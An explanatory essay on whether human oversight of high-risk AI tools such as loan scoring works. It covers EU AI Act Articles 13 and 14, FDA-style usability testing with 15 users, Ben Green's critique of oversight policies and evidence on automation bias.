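The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems such as credit scoring, not to most everyday uses of a chatbot. Article 13 requires the provider to make a high-risk system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it.

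Under the Act as passed, both articles apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but the European Commission has proposed postponing the chapter that contains them, possibly until December 2027.

Neither article explicitly requires an experiment with users. The supplier of a loan tool might provide a manual, an override button and a warning about automation bias without finding out whether they help loan officers catch more mistakes. In Skitka's flight simulations, a similar warning reduced one kind of error but not the other.

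Medical device testing offers a stricter model. In guidance published in 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration tells manufacturers to test the final design with people like its intended users, in realistic conditions. Participants carry out the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and the manufacturer investigates the cause of any mistakes. The agency recommends at least 15 people from each group of users, such as nurses and patients.

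For the loan tool, the supplier would recruit 15 working loan officers and give them a normal queue of files, some with wrong recommendations. If a confusing screen causes one officer in five to make a mistake, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will make it. If it affects one in twenty, the chance falls to 54%. A test of this size is therefore good at finding common problems, but it can't measure how often people rely too much on the tool or reveal a habit that takes months to form.

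Some critics doubt that human oversight can work, even with better rules. In 2022, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, such as spotting and overruling a wrong recommendation. The policies may then do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person overseeing it, and that person gets the blame when the algorithm fails.

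Much of the evidence on automation bias suggests that people often fail to correct an AI system's errors. Hospital clinicians, for example, became less accurate when they saw a biased model's predictions. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline are a partial counterexample, because they still investigated many serious cases that the system had scored too low. Oversight seems more likely to work when the person has information the system lacks and enough time to use it.

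Another reply is that a human reviewer does more than catch errors. Someone who is refused a loan may want a person to hear her side and take responsibility for the decision. But the reviewer may still miss the tool's mistakes, so a bank that relies on reviewers to catch them needs to test whether they do.

Before the public reviews an agency's decision to use an algorithm, Green wants the agency to show that its use is appropriate and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. For a new tool, that evidence would have to come from an experiment with the people who will oversee it.
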